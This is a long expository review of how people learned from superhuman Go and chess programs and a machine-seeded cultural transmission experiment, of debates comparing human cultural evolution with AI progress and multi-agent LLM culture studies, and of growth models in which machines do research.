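Between the 1960s and the 2000s, research productivity in the American economy fell by a factor of 8. By a rough calculation, lower average ability and later career starts might explain only part of this. If average ability fell by 37 to 53 per cent over the same decades, that accounts for a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. If a career runs to 65, starting at 38 instead of 32 cuts the research years from 33 to 27, a factor of 1.2, even counting the delay over the whole century. Together the two leave a factor of three to four unexplained. Specialisation may have reduced productivity by more than the lost years did, but the rest probably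 also reflects harder problems, cautious institutions, research that was never meant to raise growth, and the slowdown that Fort and colleagues trace to causes other than ideas.

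## What people learned from machines in Go, chess and an experiment, 2016 to 2025

Machines that make discoveries could relieve a shortage of talented researchers, or find what people have overlooked. But people can add these discoveries to the knowledge they pass on only if they can learn them. Researchers have studied such learning most closely in board games, because programs now play them far better than any person and players keep a record of every move.

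In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The 37th move of the second game became famous because it broke with the tradition of securing territory near the edge first. AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would have played it.

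Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine culture* where such moves came from. AlphaGo learned from human games and then practised against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. In 2017 another version of AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 89 games to 11.

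People had therefore missed strong moves through many centuries of serious play. There are about 94 quadrillion ways to play the first seven moves alone, so players could have tried only a tiny share of them.

### How much professionals improved

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, the superhuman program KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations. They measured a move's quality as 100 minus the gap, in percentage points, between the chance of winning after KataGo's preferred move and the chance after the player's move. If the best move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives 52, the quality is 97.

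The quality of play barely changed between 1950 and 2016, although the researchers had expected gradual improvement. Having more players did not help. The main database of professional games includes 881 players from 1946 to 1972 and 3,334 from 1992 to 2015, though part of that increase may reflect better records. After 2016, quality rose sharply. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points on average, which adds up to 18 points over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60. Against an opponent who had not improved, that would raise a player's chance of winning an even game from 50 to 68 per cent.

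The improvement began in 2017, when free programs of similar strength to AlphaGo came out, not immediately after its victory. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of the release and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones. The best evidence that the programs caused the improvement is that Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to them, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

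One weakness of the measure is that KataGo resembles the programs players trained with, so a player who picked up its habits would score higher even where those habits did not help. But moving closer to the choices of programs like KataGo should usually mean playing better, because these programs beat every human player.

### Memory or understanding

Players could also score higher by simply memorising a program's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested whether this explained the improvement. One of their tests removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the data. The quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016.

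This is weaker evidence than it looks, because memorising changes which moves are left in the average. Suppose players used to choose a different move from the program in 60 positions out of 100, losing ten points in each of ten positions and one point in each of the other 50. The average loss over those 60 moves is 2.5 points. If they then memorised the right answers to the ten worst positions and learned nothing else, only the 50 one-point errors would remain, and the average loss would fall to one point.

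The later moves are stronger evidence that players did more than memorise. By move 21, 99 per cent of games differed from every earlier game in the data, so nobody could have memorised what to do in the position as a whole. Yet quality rose for moves 21 to 50, and for players' replies just after an opponent first departed from the program's preferred moves. Some of the gain may come from memorising better standard sequences for one corner of the board, which recur in otherwise new positions, although a player still has to judge which sequence suits the rest of the board.

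Players also became more willing to try something new. The researchers found the move at which each game first differed from all earlier games. This move had been coming later because the record of past games kept growing, but it suddenly came earlier after the new programs appeared. To avoid counting players as original when they copied a program, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, and found that the trend hardly changed.

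Before 2016, the move that made a game unique was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse. Shin and colleagues suggest that novelty may have improved play, but acknowledge that their data do not establish this. Players may also have experimented more because they understood the game better.

The kind of access people had to the machine seems to have mattered. An earlier study of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), concluded that seeing a program's reasoning seems to improve people's decisions. This fits the timing of players' improvement. They could replay AlphaGo's games from March 2016, but they improved only when they could enter their own positions into a program and see how it rated each move. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise from the same year in how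 often human moves matched a program's.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the opening moves of 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, a longer period, and found much less change. The mix of first and second moves shifted abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas the early 1930s had produced many. The two studies are compatible because Beheim followed broad types of opening, while Shin and colleagues followed exact sequences. Players seem to have kept their familiar openings and changed how they continued them.

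### Teaching new ideas to chess champions

Go players had to work out for themselves what they could learn from the programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract knowledge directly from AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, which learned chess only by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations.

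AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a concept as a list of weights, v, most of them zero. The weighted sum v·z had to be higher at every step of the line AlphaZero chose than at the same step of a line it rejected. As a toy example, suppose that z has only three numbers, and that the chosen line leads to (2, 5, 1) and the rejected one to (3, 1, 1). The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so the middle number captures something that AlphaZero prefers in this position, even if nobody has named it before.

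This produces many candidates, including ordinary chess ideas and patterns that apply to a single position. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. The earlier version trained on some of these positions, and the researchers checked whether it improved on others. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers also removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, which patterns from human games described as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates remained.

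Teaching was much faster than discovery, at least between machines. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the machine being taught reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

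| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness allowed White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better several moves later. Players know each of these ideas separately, but a grandmaster who studied this concept called the way AlphaZero combined them "not natural". He solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

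The scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they suggest, though it is probably real. No comparison group took both sets of puzzles without the lesson, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A puzzle counted as solved when a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, and nobody measured whether the grandmasters later won more games.

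### An experiment that took the machines away

Go players still train with their programs, so their play cannot show whether the new knowledge would survive without the programs. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 1,155 people, reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026; preprint 2025). They formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half contained only people. In the other half, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation and none afterwards.

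Players moved through a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 one-way links. They made ten moves, each along a link worth between −50 and 400 points, and could see only the links leading out of the node they were on. The links worth 400 were in a part of the network reachable only by accepting at least three losses of 50. Someone who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, from ten links worth 200 each. Someone who accepted three losses and then collected 400 seven times earned 2,650.

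The machine was a small neural network that learned by trial and error and received only the information a person would see. It practised on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while people in the first generation had time for six networks. It first settled on the greedy strategy and later found the better one.

From the second generation on, people practised on two networks. They then saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which. They watched their chosen player solve a network, copied the moves, solved the same network alone and saw how they had done. After four of these lessons they solved four more networks alone, and the next generation could watch those solutions. Each network was new to them, so a route copied from one was no use on another.

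In the human-only populations, one of 600 people discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People avoided losses so consistently that their odds of taking a path with three losses were less than a third of the odds under random moves. The same kind of shared bias stopped the arrowhead designs from improving.

In the mixed populations, 90 per cent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. In nine of the 15 populations, people used the strategy in every generation after the first. In the other six, it reached at least one person and then disappeared. The mixed populations' advantage over the human-only ones fell from about 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the last.

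Many players could also explain the strategy. When the researchers asked players to describe their strategy in writing, 30 to 50 per cent of those in each later generation of the mixed populations mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody in the human-only populations did, except in the one population that found the strategy itself. The next generation never saw these descriptions, so the strategy spread through demonstrations alone.

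### Three conditions for lasting adoption

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that people permanently adopt a machine's discovery only if they are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. They use "discovery difficulty" for how hard a solution is to find and "transmission difficulty" for how hard it is to teach. They explored these conditions in a simulation of 20 generations of 20 agents, with five machines in the first generation.

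Simulated people made ten attempts in a lifetime to find a strategy, and on average aimed only one in 100 attempts at the better strategy. The machines made between 1,000 and 100,000 attempts, and the researchers varied how biased the machines were. The table applies these settings to a strategy that takes an average of 10,000 well-aimed attempts to find.

| Who searches | Attempts at the better strategy | Chance of finding it |
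|---|---|---|
| 400 people over 20 generations | 40 | 0.4% |
| Five machines, 1,000 attempts each, same bias as people | 50 | 0.5% |
| Five machines, 1,000 attempts each, no bias | 2,500 | 22% |
| Five machines, 100,000 attempts each, same bias as people | 5,000 | 39% |
| Five machines, 100,000 attempts each, no bias | 250,000 | almost 100% |

Machines can therefore find what people miss by searching more, by searching without people's bias, or both. But a strategy that people rarely manage to learn soon disappears. Suppose everyone tries to learn it, each with a one in ten chance of success. In a generation of 20, there is about a 12 per cent chance that no one learns it, and the strategy has about a 90 per cent chance of dying out within 20 generations. In a generation of eight, as in the experiment, the chance that no one learns it is 43 per cent. This is why larger populations can keep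 harder skills, as in Henrich's model.

Recognising the better strategy matters too. In the simulation, the strategy failed to spread when rewards were so noisy that learners could not tell who was doing well. An earlier version of the simulation, in the preprint *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), compared learners who copied the best performer with learners who copied somebody at random. Machines produced a lasting benefit only when learners copied the best performer.

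The experiment met all three conditions because the researchers designed it to. In their pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help but could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves, so the researchers chose a final task between these extremes. The experiment therefore shows that discoveries of this kind can exist, but not how common they are.

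### Results that people can use but not learn

In their 2023 article, Brinkmann and colleagues define machine culture as culture that machines generate or mediate. They argue that machines affect all three parts of cultural evolution. AlphaGo added variation by producing new moves, chatbots contribute to transmission when people learn from them, and online recommendation systems influence selection by determining what people see.

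Their account also explains why some discoveries are easier to pass on than others. People rarely pass on raw information. They compress it into something shorter, such as a rule or a theory, which is easier to learn than a long list of cases. The best strategy in the network experiment compresses well, since "accept the early losses" applies to thousands of different networks. A neural network can store regularities that nobody knows how to compress this way.

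DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Biologists use its predictions, but according to Brinkmann and colleagues' 2026 paper, its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold, whereas AlphaGo's did for Go. If AlphaFold and its copies disappeared, people would keep their saved predictions but could not make new ones.

Violin makers did not understand acoustics, but an apprentice could copy a better sound hole and teach the next apprentice to do the same. People can pass on AlphaFold and its results, but its skill at predicting protein structures stays in the program. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that scientists may then spend more effort collecting data to improve such models and less refining theories. Knowledge could still grow, but it would depend on people keeping the machines running.

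### What machines relieved and what they did not

In both games and in the experiment, machines made it easier to find better strategies. Professional Go had improved little in 66 years, and 599 of the 600 people in the human-only populations did not find the better strategy on their own. People's ability to learn remained a limit. Go players stopped improving within two years of getting the programs, although the programs were still far stronger. Beheim notes that no human player has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The Elo scale predicts results from the difference between two ratings, and it implies that the best human player would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

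In Mesoudi's model, making invention easier barely raised the limit on what people can learn, while making copying easier raised it a great deal. If the model is right, machines that only find things will bring people to that limit sooner, while machines that teach well could raise it.

Games are unusually favourable to machine discovery because their rules are exact, a program can play millions of games at little expense, and the result shows who played better. A biologist or an engineer may wait years to learn whether an idea works, which makes it harder to search for a better answer and to recognise one. The people in these studies also differed from students who need years of training before they can understand a machine's discovery. The network task takes a few minutes to learn, and the grandmasters had spent their lives on chess.

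Neither the grandmasters nor the volunteers received any explanation of what they saw, so these studies may underestimate what people could learn from a machine that teaches. Brinkmann and colleagues cite experiments in which teaching became more valuable as the task became more complex. Good explanations might help people learn some of the harder discoveries, if those discoveries can be explained briefly enough.

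## Arguments from human evolution to machine progress, 2018 to 2025

In nearly all the models of culture described so far, how well or how fast one person can learn from another limits the growth of knowledge. A learner that copies without effort or error might escape this limit. For example, a grandmaster has to study AlphaZero's games and guess the reasons for its moves, but another computer can copy its network. Some forecasters go further and expect machines to repeat, much faster, the jump our ancestors made when their culture began to accumulate.

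### Three limits on human minds

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Thomas Griffiths, a co-author of the arrowhead experiment, explains much of human intelligence by three limits. He argues that people have limited time to learn, limited computation because each has only one brain, and limited communication because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

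People have to learn everything they know in less than a million hours. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token counts as a word, someone speaking at 150 words a minute without a pause would need about 5,000 years to say them all. People can learn quickly from far less data because they start with strong expectations about the world, but such expectations can also mislead them, as they did the volunteers who designed arrowheads.

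A person has only one brain, and so has to break a hard problem into parts. People who solve a Rubik's cube often finish one side first. The fastest human methods take about 50 moves and a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences, which fit in a short booklet. A computer can solve any cube in 20 moves or fewer by looking up the answer in an enormous table. Griffiths thinks Go players find machine moves alien for the same reason, since a program may choose a move for a small advantage many steps later and not for any goal a person could name. Discoveries that take a great deal of computation may therefore be the hardest for people to learn.

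In this account, cumulative culture is how humans cope with limited communication. Language, teaching, writing and the division of labour let people solve problems that one person lacks the time or brainpower to solve alone. Machines can do without these because if one robot is destroyed, another can continue with its data, and a thousand copies can gather experience at the same time to train a single network.

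In Mesoudi's second model, people copy old pieces of knowledge before inventing new ones, and knowledge stops growing at 199 pieces because copying them takes up almost the whole lifetime. If copying took no effort, every generation could spend its full 1,000 units on 100 attempts at invention and add about 50 pieces, for ever. Growth would speed up only if there were more inventors, or if inventors got better as the stock of knowledge grew.

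Machines also have limits. Griffiths points out that data are scarce in particle physics and cosmology, no matter how fast a machine learns. More computation costs money. Models can copy knowledge from each other exactly only if they share a design; otherwise they have to learn from text or examples, as people do.

### The forecasting argument

Some forecasters reason from human evolution to AI in four steps.

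1. People separated from the other apes recently in evolutionary terms, and their brains grew gradually.
2. What people could do did not grow in proportion. Once culture began to accumulate, they pulled far ahead of every other ape.
3. So a modest change in individual ability can produce an enormous change in what a population can do, if it takes the population past a threshold.
4. AI developers may cross a similar threshold, and what their systems can do would then jump.

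In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, knowledge favours larger brains and larger brains hold more knowledge, which supports the second and third steps. The simulation also weakens the objection that evolution may not have selected for general ability until late, so that the jump was a change in evolution's direction and not its speed. In the simulation, selection favours individuals who learn well from others as soon as there is enough worth learning.

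One argument from human evolution suggests that progress in machines depends at first on how well each system learns by itself. Once systems are worth copying, they can build on one another's work, and the whole population improves much faster. It is uncertain whether developers would have to add a special ability to learn from others. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that people build this ability from general ones such as attention and working memory. If so, machines with those general abilities might acquire it without anyone planning it.

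According to Metacast's *Why Humans Survived and Smarter Species Didn't* (2025), the transcript of a podcast interview with Henrich, large brains have drawbacks, and while nobody nearby knows much, an individual does better to use its brain for solving problems alone. Nobody then puts effort into learning from others, so the stock of knowledge never grows. Henrich thinks several things helped our ancestors escape this trap. The climate changed too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough for parents' knowledge to stay useful, and our ancestors had hands that could use tools. They probably also lived in large groups for protection against predators, which made it more likely that somebody was doing something worth copying. A language model never faces this trap, because it starts with an immense amount of human writing to learn from.

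Henrich is much less sure what gave people their later advantage. Genetic evidence suggests that about 70,000 years ago a group of perhaps 10,000 people at most began to spread from the Near East across Eurasia, where other kinds of human already lived. One of these, the Neanderthals, had larger brains than the newcomers, and geneticists have found no obvious large change in the newcomers' DNA. Henrich suggests that the advantage came from better weapons or from institutions that connected more people, but says nobody knows.

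The jump was also slow by modern standards. On Kremer's figures, world population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, and at that rate it takes at least 69,000 years to double. This average may hide faster spurts, since Henrich describes repeated expansions and collapses. Still, if culture caused a sudden change in human ability, the change took a very long time to affect population size. Anyone who uses it to predict a jump in AI within months or years has to explain why machines would change so much faster. The usual explanations are that machines can be copied and can learn in parallel.

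### Did evolution waste what brains learned?

In 2023 Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect such a jump. He said that brains had always learned quickly, but nearly everything an animal learned died with it, and natural selection could only change the genes a little each generation.

He illustrates the waste with an estimate. A brain that makes two small changes a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Even if people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. The exact figure means little, because the estimate treats one change in a brain as equal to a generation of selection. But it explains how human ability could increase sharply without a similar change in the brain, once people had found a way around a single bottleneck,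 the loss of each generation's learning.

Pope argues that developers do not build AI in this wasteful way. They use most of their computing power on one large training run and keep the result, so there is no equally large amount of lost learning to recover. New models do start from scratch, but each uses several times more computing power than the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest, so saving what they learned would add little.

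Pope does not rule out rapid progress, which he thinks could come from AI systems that do AI research or from systems that seek out the data they need to improve. He expects both to bring a smaller jump than culture brought to people, with time for experiments along the way. Whether machine researchers could set off a self-sustaining acceleration is a question for growth models, and human evolution doesn't settle it.

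Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, replied later that year that nobody understands the origins of human culture well enough to support this argument. Animals pass on a good deal without genes, through teaching, imitation, and things like the dams that beavers leave to their offspring. In parts of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, which suggests that a lot of machinery for imitation had already evolved. Kulveit finds it strange that animals did not evolve to pass on more learning much earlier if doing so was so valuable and easy.

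He offers another story, in which cultural evolution was a new kind of search, carried out by many brains at once, that found things such as fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists. As an illustration, he imagines that anyone who repeats one particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that makes them much more successful at surviving and reproducing. Every animal might have enough memory to repeat the string, but nothing happens until one of them finds it. The barrier in that case is a missing discovery, and progress after it could be very sudden.

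Pope answered that other animals' channels for passing on knowledge were already full. Each generation gets a fixed amount of knowledge through them beyond what its genes provide, so the total levels off, while human culture keeps adding to what it passes on. Kulveit replied with the example of old telephone wires, which carried far more information once people connected modems to them. Symbolic language may have similarly increased how much people could pass on through imitation, and such an improvement can happen quickly.

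Kulveit makes the better case about the past, because Pope's argument requires a particular cause for the human jump in ability and the evidence doesn't identify one. That doesn't mean AI will make a similar jump. One species crossed the threshold once, and a single case can't show how narrow the threshold is or whether one exists for machines. The human record does establish that populations with similar brains can end up with very different abilities, depending on what they inherit and how many people they can learn from.

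*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites an argument by Henry Farrell and colleagues that large models, like the printing press, are a cultural technology that reorganises what people have already produced. A language model therefore starts with much of what human culture accumulated over millennia.

But Pope's claim that AI training wastes little covers only the training run. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to see whether the information carried over. It did not, because the conversation did not change the model's network. An AI agent that spends a day learning how a piece of software behaves also loses what it learned unless someone stores it. This loss resembles the one that Pope thinks culture overcame. How much AI would gain from ending it is unknown, because much of what each copy learns may be of no use to the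 others.

### Machines as a collective brain

In the same interview, Dwarkesh Patel, the host, made the case to Henrich for a jump. He argued that future AI systems could copy everything they know, communicate without words and run in populations of billions. If innovation depends on the number of minds and how well they are connected, such a population should far surpass people.

Henrich saw great potential in this but had several reservations. Many innovations begin as copying mistakes that turn out better than the original. Chance meetings matter too, and he pointed to a study of Silicon Valley in which firms cited each other's patents more often if their employees went to the same coffee shops. Wars, bad weather and epidemics also force human societies to try new things. He worried about a system that was too uniform and met too few surprises. He also thought perfect copying could preserve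 a solution after the conditions it suited had gone, though keeping many different versions would help.

Henrich's 2004 model shows why uniformity matters. Skill changes by β ln N − α in each generation, where N is the population size, α is the loss from imperfect copying and β is the spread in skill among learners. Perfect copying reduces α to zero, but if every copy also behaves identically, β is zero too, and skill stays the same however many copies there are. Patel remarked that the mistakes people complain about in language models might supply the variation, and Henrich agreed that there might be a way to harness them. Random errors help, though, only if something picks out the few good ones.

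Henrich's other reservation was about goals. He said that people care about things and want to invent, and for the time being he was more interested in using AI to help groups of people solve problems. He had no strong opinions about what billions of communicating AIs might do.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), all but one of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that the bottleneck in AI is moving from absorbing existing data to producing new data. A program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped start quantum physics, could not have predicted its result. A program can generate its own experience by acting in the world, but in a small, unchanging world it soon repeats the same actions and learns nothing more.

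Their remedy is a population of agents that keep changing one another's circumstances. Competition for resources pushes agents to find unused opportunities. Rivals who improve together keep giving each other challenges at the right level, which is how programs that play against themselves learn. Agents that recognise one another can cooperate and imitate. Groups can also become units in their own right, and language lets their members store knowledge beyond any one member's memory.

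In their proposal, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain why earlier systems fell short. In games between two opponents, skilled players end up cycling through a few strategies, each beaten by the next, as in rock, paper, scissors, and no new strategies appear. When inventing takes a lot of effort, imitators do better than inventors, until there is little left worth imitating. An agent that only imitates can learn only what it can already observe. They expect these mechanisms to work better together than alone, but offer no experiment that combines them.

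### Agents that inherit from other agents

By then, Cook (2024) had reported in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* that, in experiments, simple agents trained by trial and error improved over generations when their training balanced learning from others with learning on their own.

Later experiments used language models, where drift is easy to mistake for improvement. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes ran a game of giving for ten generations. The better-scoring half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. The design could not show that selection caused these changes. A model that tends to write slightly kinder strategies each time would become kinder over ten generations regardless of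 which agents survived, much as chains of people drifted towards the arrowhead they expected. The 2026 study therefore adds a comparison group without selection.

Selection had a large effect in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) had four small language models solve problems in repeated rounds. A solution entered the shared memory only if all the other models accepted it, and each model then retrained on that memory. Each model's average score on four tests rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points, and the weaker models gained most.

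| Version of the system | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| The four models before they began | 41.5 |
| Complete system | 54.8 |
| Without shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without retraining | 45.5 |
| Without checking by the other models | 37.8 |

Without checking, the models trained on one another's mistakes and ended up worse than they started. The ratchet therefore depended on checking as well as copying. But the small models were catching up with much larger ones that could already solve such problems, so the experiment does not show a population discovering anything new.

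*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures what agents lose when they hand over their work, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. The layout changed every time, so only the rules were worth passing on. A model given a correct summary of the rules in at most 300 characters reached the goal in 96 per cent of its games, but without a summary it almost never did.

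Liu compared one agent that played eight games in a row, remembering everything, with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left a 300-character note for the next. In all six models tested, the chain learned less. In four of the models, the chain's level after eight games matched the single agent's after about four, and in the other two it matched the single agent's after about three. Boyd and Richerson's test for cumulative culture is whether a population gets further than an individual could, and here the individual got further in the same number of games.

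Liu changed what the agents could read to find out where the chain fell behind. The table shows the average score out of five for the model GPT-6.1 Sol in the last four games.

| Who plays, and with what | Score |
|---|---|
| New agent each time, with a note based on the last note and one game | 1.65 |
| New agent each time, with a note based on the full record of all games | 3.47 |
| New agent each time, with the full record itself | 4.29 |
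| The same agent throughout | 4.24 |

These are the ten games in which the model lost the most, so the gaps are larger than usual. Across all 56 games, notes based on the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

A new agent with the full record did as well as an agent that had played every game, which supports Griffiths's view that machines can share experience in a way people cannot. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. Some rules become visible only after several games, so no single agent had enough evidence to find them, and the clues disappeared from the notes because the agents didn't yet know they mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol carried a correct fact into its next note 89 per cent of the time, but added a missing one only 14 per cent of the time. Telling agents to write better notes hardly helped.

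The full record worked so well partly because eight short games fit into what a model can read at once. The records of a long research programme would not fit, so each new agent would have to use part of its capacity for reading, much as Mesoudi's learners use part of theirs for copying. The two strongest models lost the smallest share of what a single agent learned, 19 and 26 per cent against 30 to 48 per cent for the other four, but they still lost some of it in the games they could only just learn. Problems at the frontier of research are, almost by definition, also hard to work out from one attempt.

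People may do better at this. Liu's design follows a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of eight people, each with two lives in an unfamiliar video game, learned about as fast as people with unlimited lives. But those players could pass on a route through the game as well as its rules, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

Agents do better working side by side than passing short notes down a chain. In *CORAL* (2026), four agents shared code and notes while trying to improve a program. Of 596 attempts, 36 per cent started from another agent's work. Of these, 17 per cent were improvements, against 9 per cent of all attempts, which implies about 4.5 per cent for the other attempts. Two-thirds of the new records came from building on another agent's work. Some of this advantage probably arises because agents choose the most promising work to build on.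 All four ended with the same best score, so the experiment doesn't show whether four agents got further than one would have with four times as many attempts.

Other experiments set agents no task and look for culture in what they do. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents with short lives gather energy in a simulated world and leave written texts that outlast them. The study found families of texts that descended from one another, along with attempts at government. These families meet fewer of the conditions for cumulative culture than the violin does, because another AI system classified the texts and a text can become more elaborate without becoming more useful. *GlossoGen* (2026) found that agents could pass on languages they had invented, even to agents that could not have invented them. It concludes only that present models have the foundations for cumulative culture, not that they accumulate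 improvements over many generations.

Several groups are trying to give agents a lasting stock of knowledge. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents that could rewrite their own code built a memory without being told to. Separate AI discovery projects rarely pool their results, and *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a public platform meant to address this, where agents reuse one another's partial solutions. In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026), agents discuss their attempts in a forum, and the system condenses the discussion for the next generation. Because the agents never change, any improvement must come from what they inherit.

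Such stores can preserve errors as well as discoveries. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) therefore proposes recording the source of each piece of knowledge and the conditions under which it holds, so that later agents can test and revise it. Liu's results suggest keeping the raw evidence too, since a later agent may see a pattern that the agent that collected it missed.

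## Growth models with machine researchers, 2017 to 2026

Most models in which machines do research start from the growth equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, usually written as Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^φ. A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the new technology researchers add in a year, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ corresponds to ψ in Kremer's estimates. It describes how well researchers' efforts add up, and is below one when they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ again measures how much past discoveries help researchers make new ones, or hinder them if φ is negative.

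When L counts people, it can grow only through growth in the population or in the share of people who do research. Suppose instead that copies of a computer program do all the research on a fixed set of chips. Better technology makes the program more efficient, so the same chips run more copies. If the number of copies rises in proportion to A, then L^λ is proportional to A^λ, and new technology per year is proportional to A^(λ + φ). The growth rate rises with A if λ + φ is above one and falls if it is below one.

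With λ at one, growth therefore speeds up whenever φ is above zero. Kremer's estimate of φ was 0.4, which would mean acceleration. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy imply −2.4, which would mean that growth fades even when machines do all the research, because discovery gets harder faster than the machines improve. But each advance might improve the machines by more than 1 per cent for every 1 per cent it adds to technology as a whole. If it improved them by 4 per cent, the sum would be 4 − 2.4, or 1.6, and growth would speed up.

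In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones (who wrote about the burden of knowledge) and Charles Jones divide both production and research into many tasks, which machines gradually take over. If machines eventually do every task in both, growth can rise without limit. If some essential tasks remain with people, those tasks hold growth back however good the machines become. The economist William Baumol had described the same problem in the performing arts. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago, so as factory goods get cheaper, concerts become relatively more expensive.

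### Weak links

Kremer named his 1993 "O-ring" theory of economic development after the rubber seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Economists now use the term "weak links" for essential tasks that limit a whole project however well the rest of it goes. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea to computers. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than they had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have expected the American economy to grow faster than 2 per cent a year, the rate at which it continued to grow.

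In the formal version, total output Y depends on the amount of each task the economy completes (Y₁, Y₂ and so on), according to the formula Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above one, enough of some tasks can replace the others altogether. If σ is below one, the tasks are complements and every one is essential.

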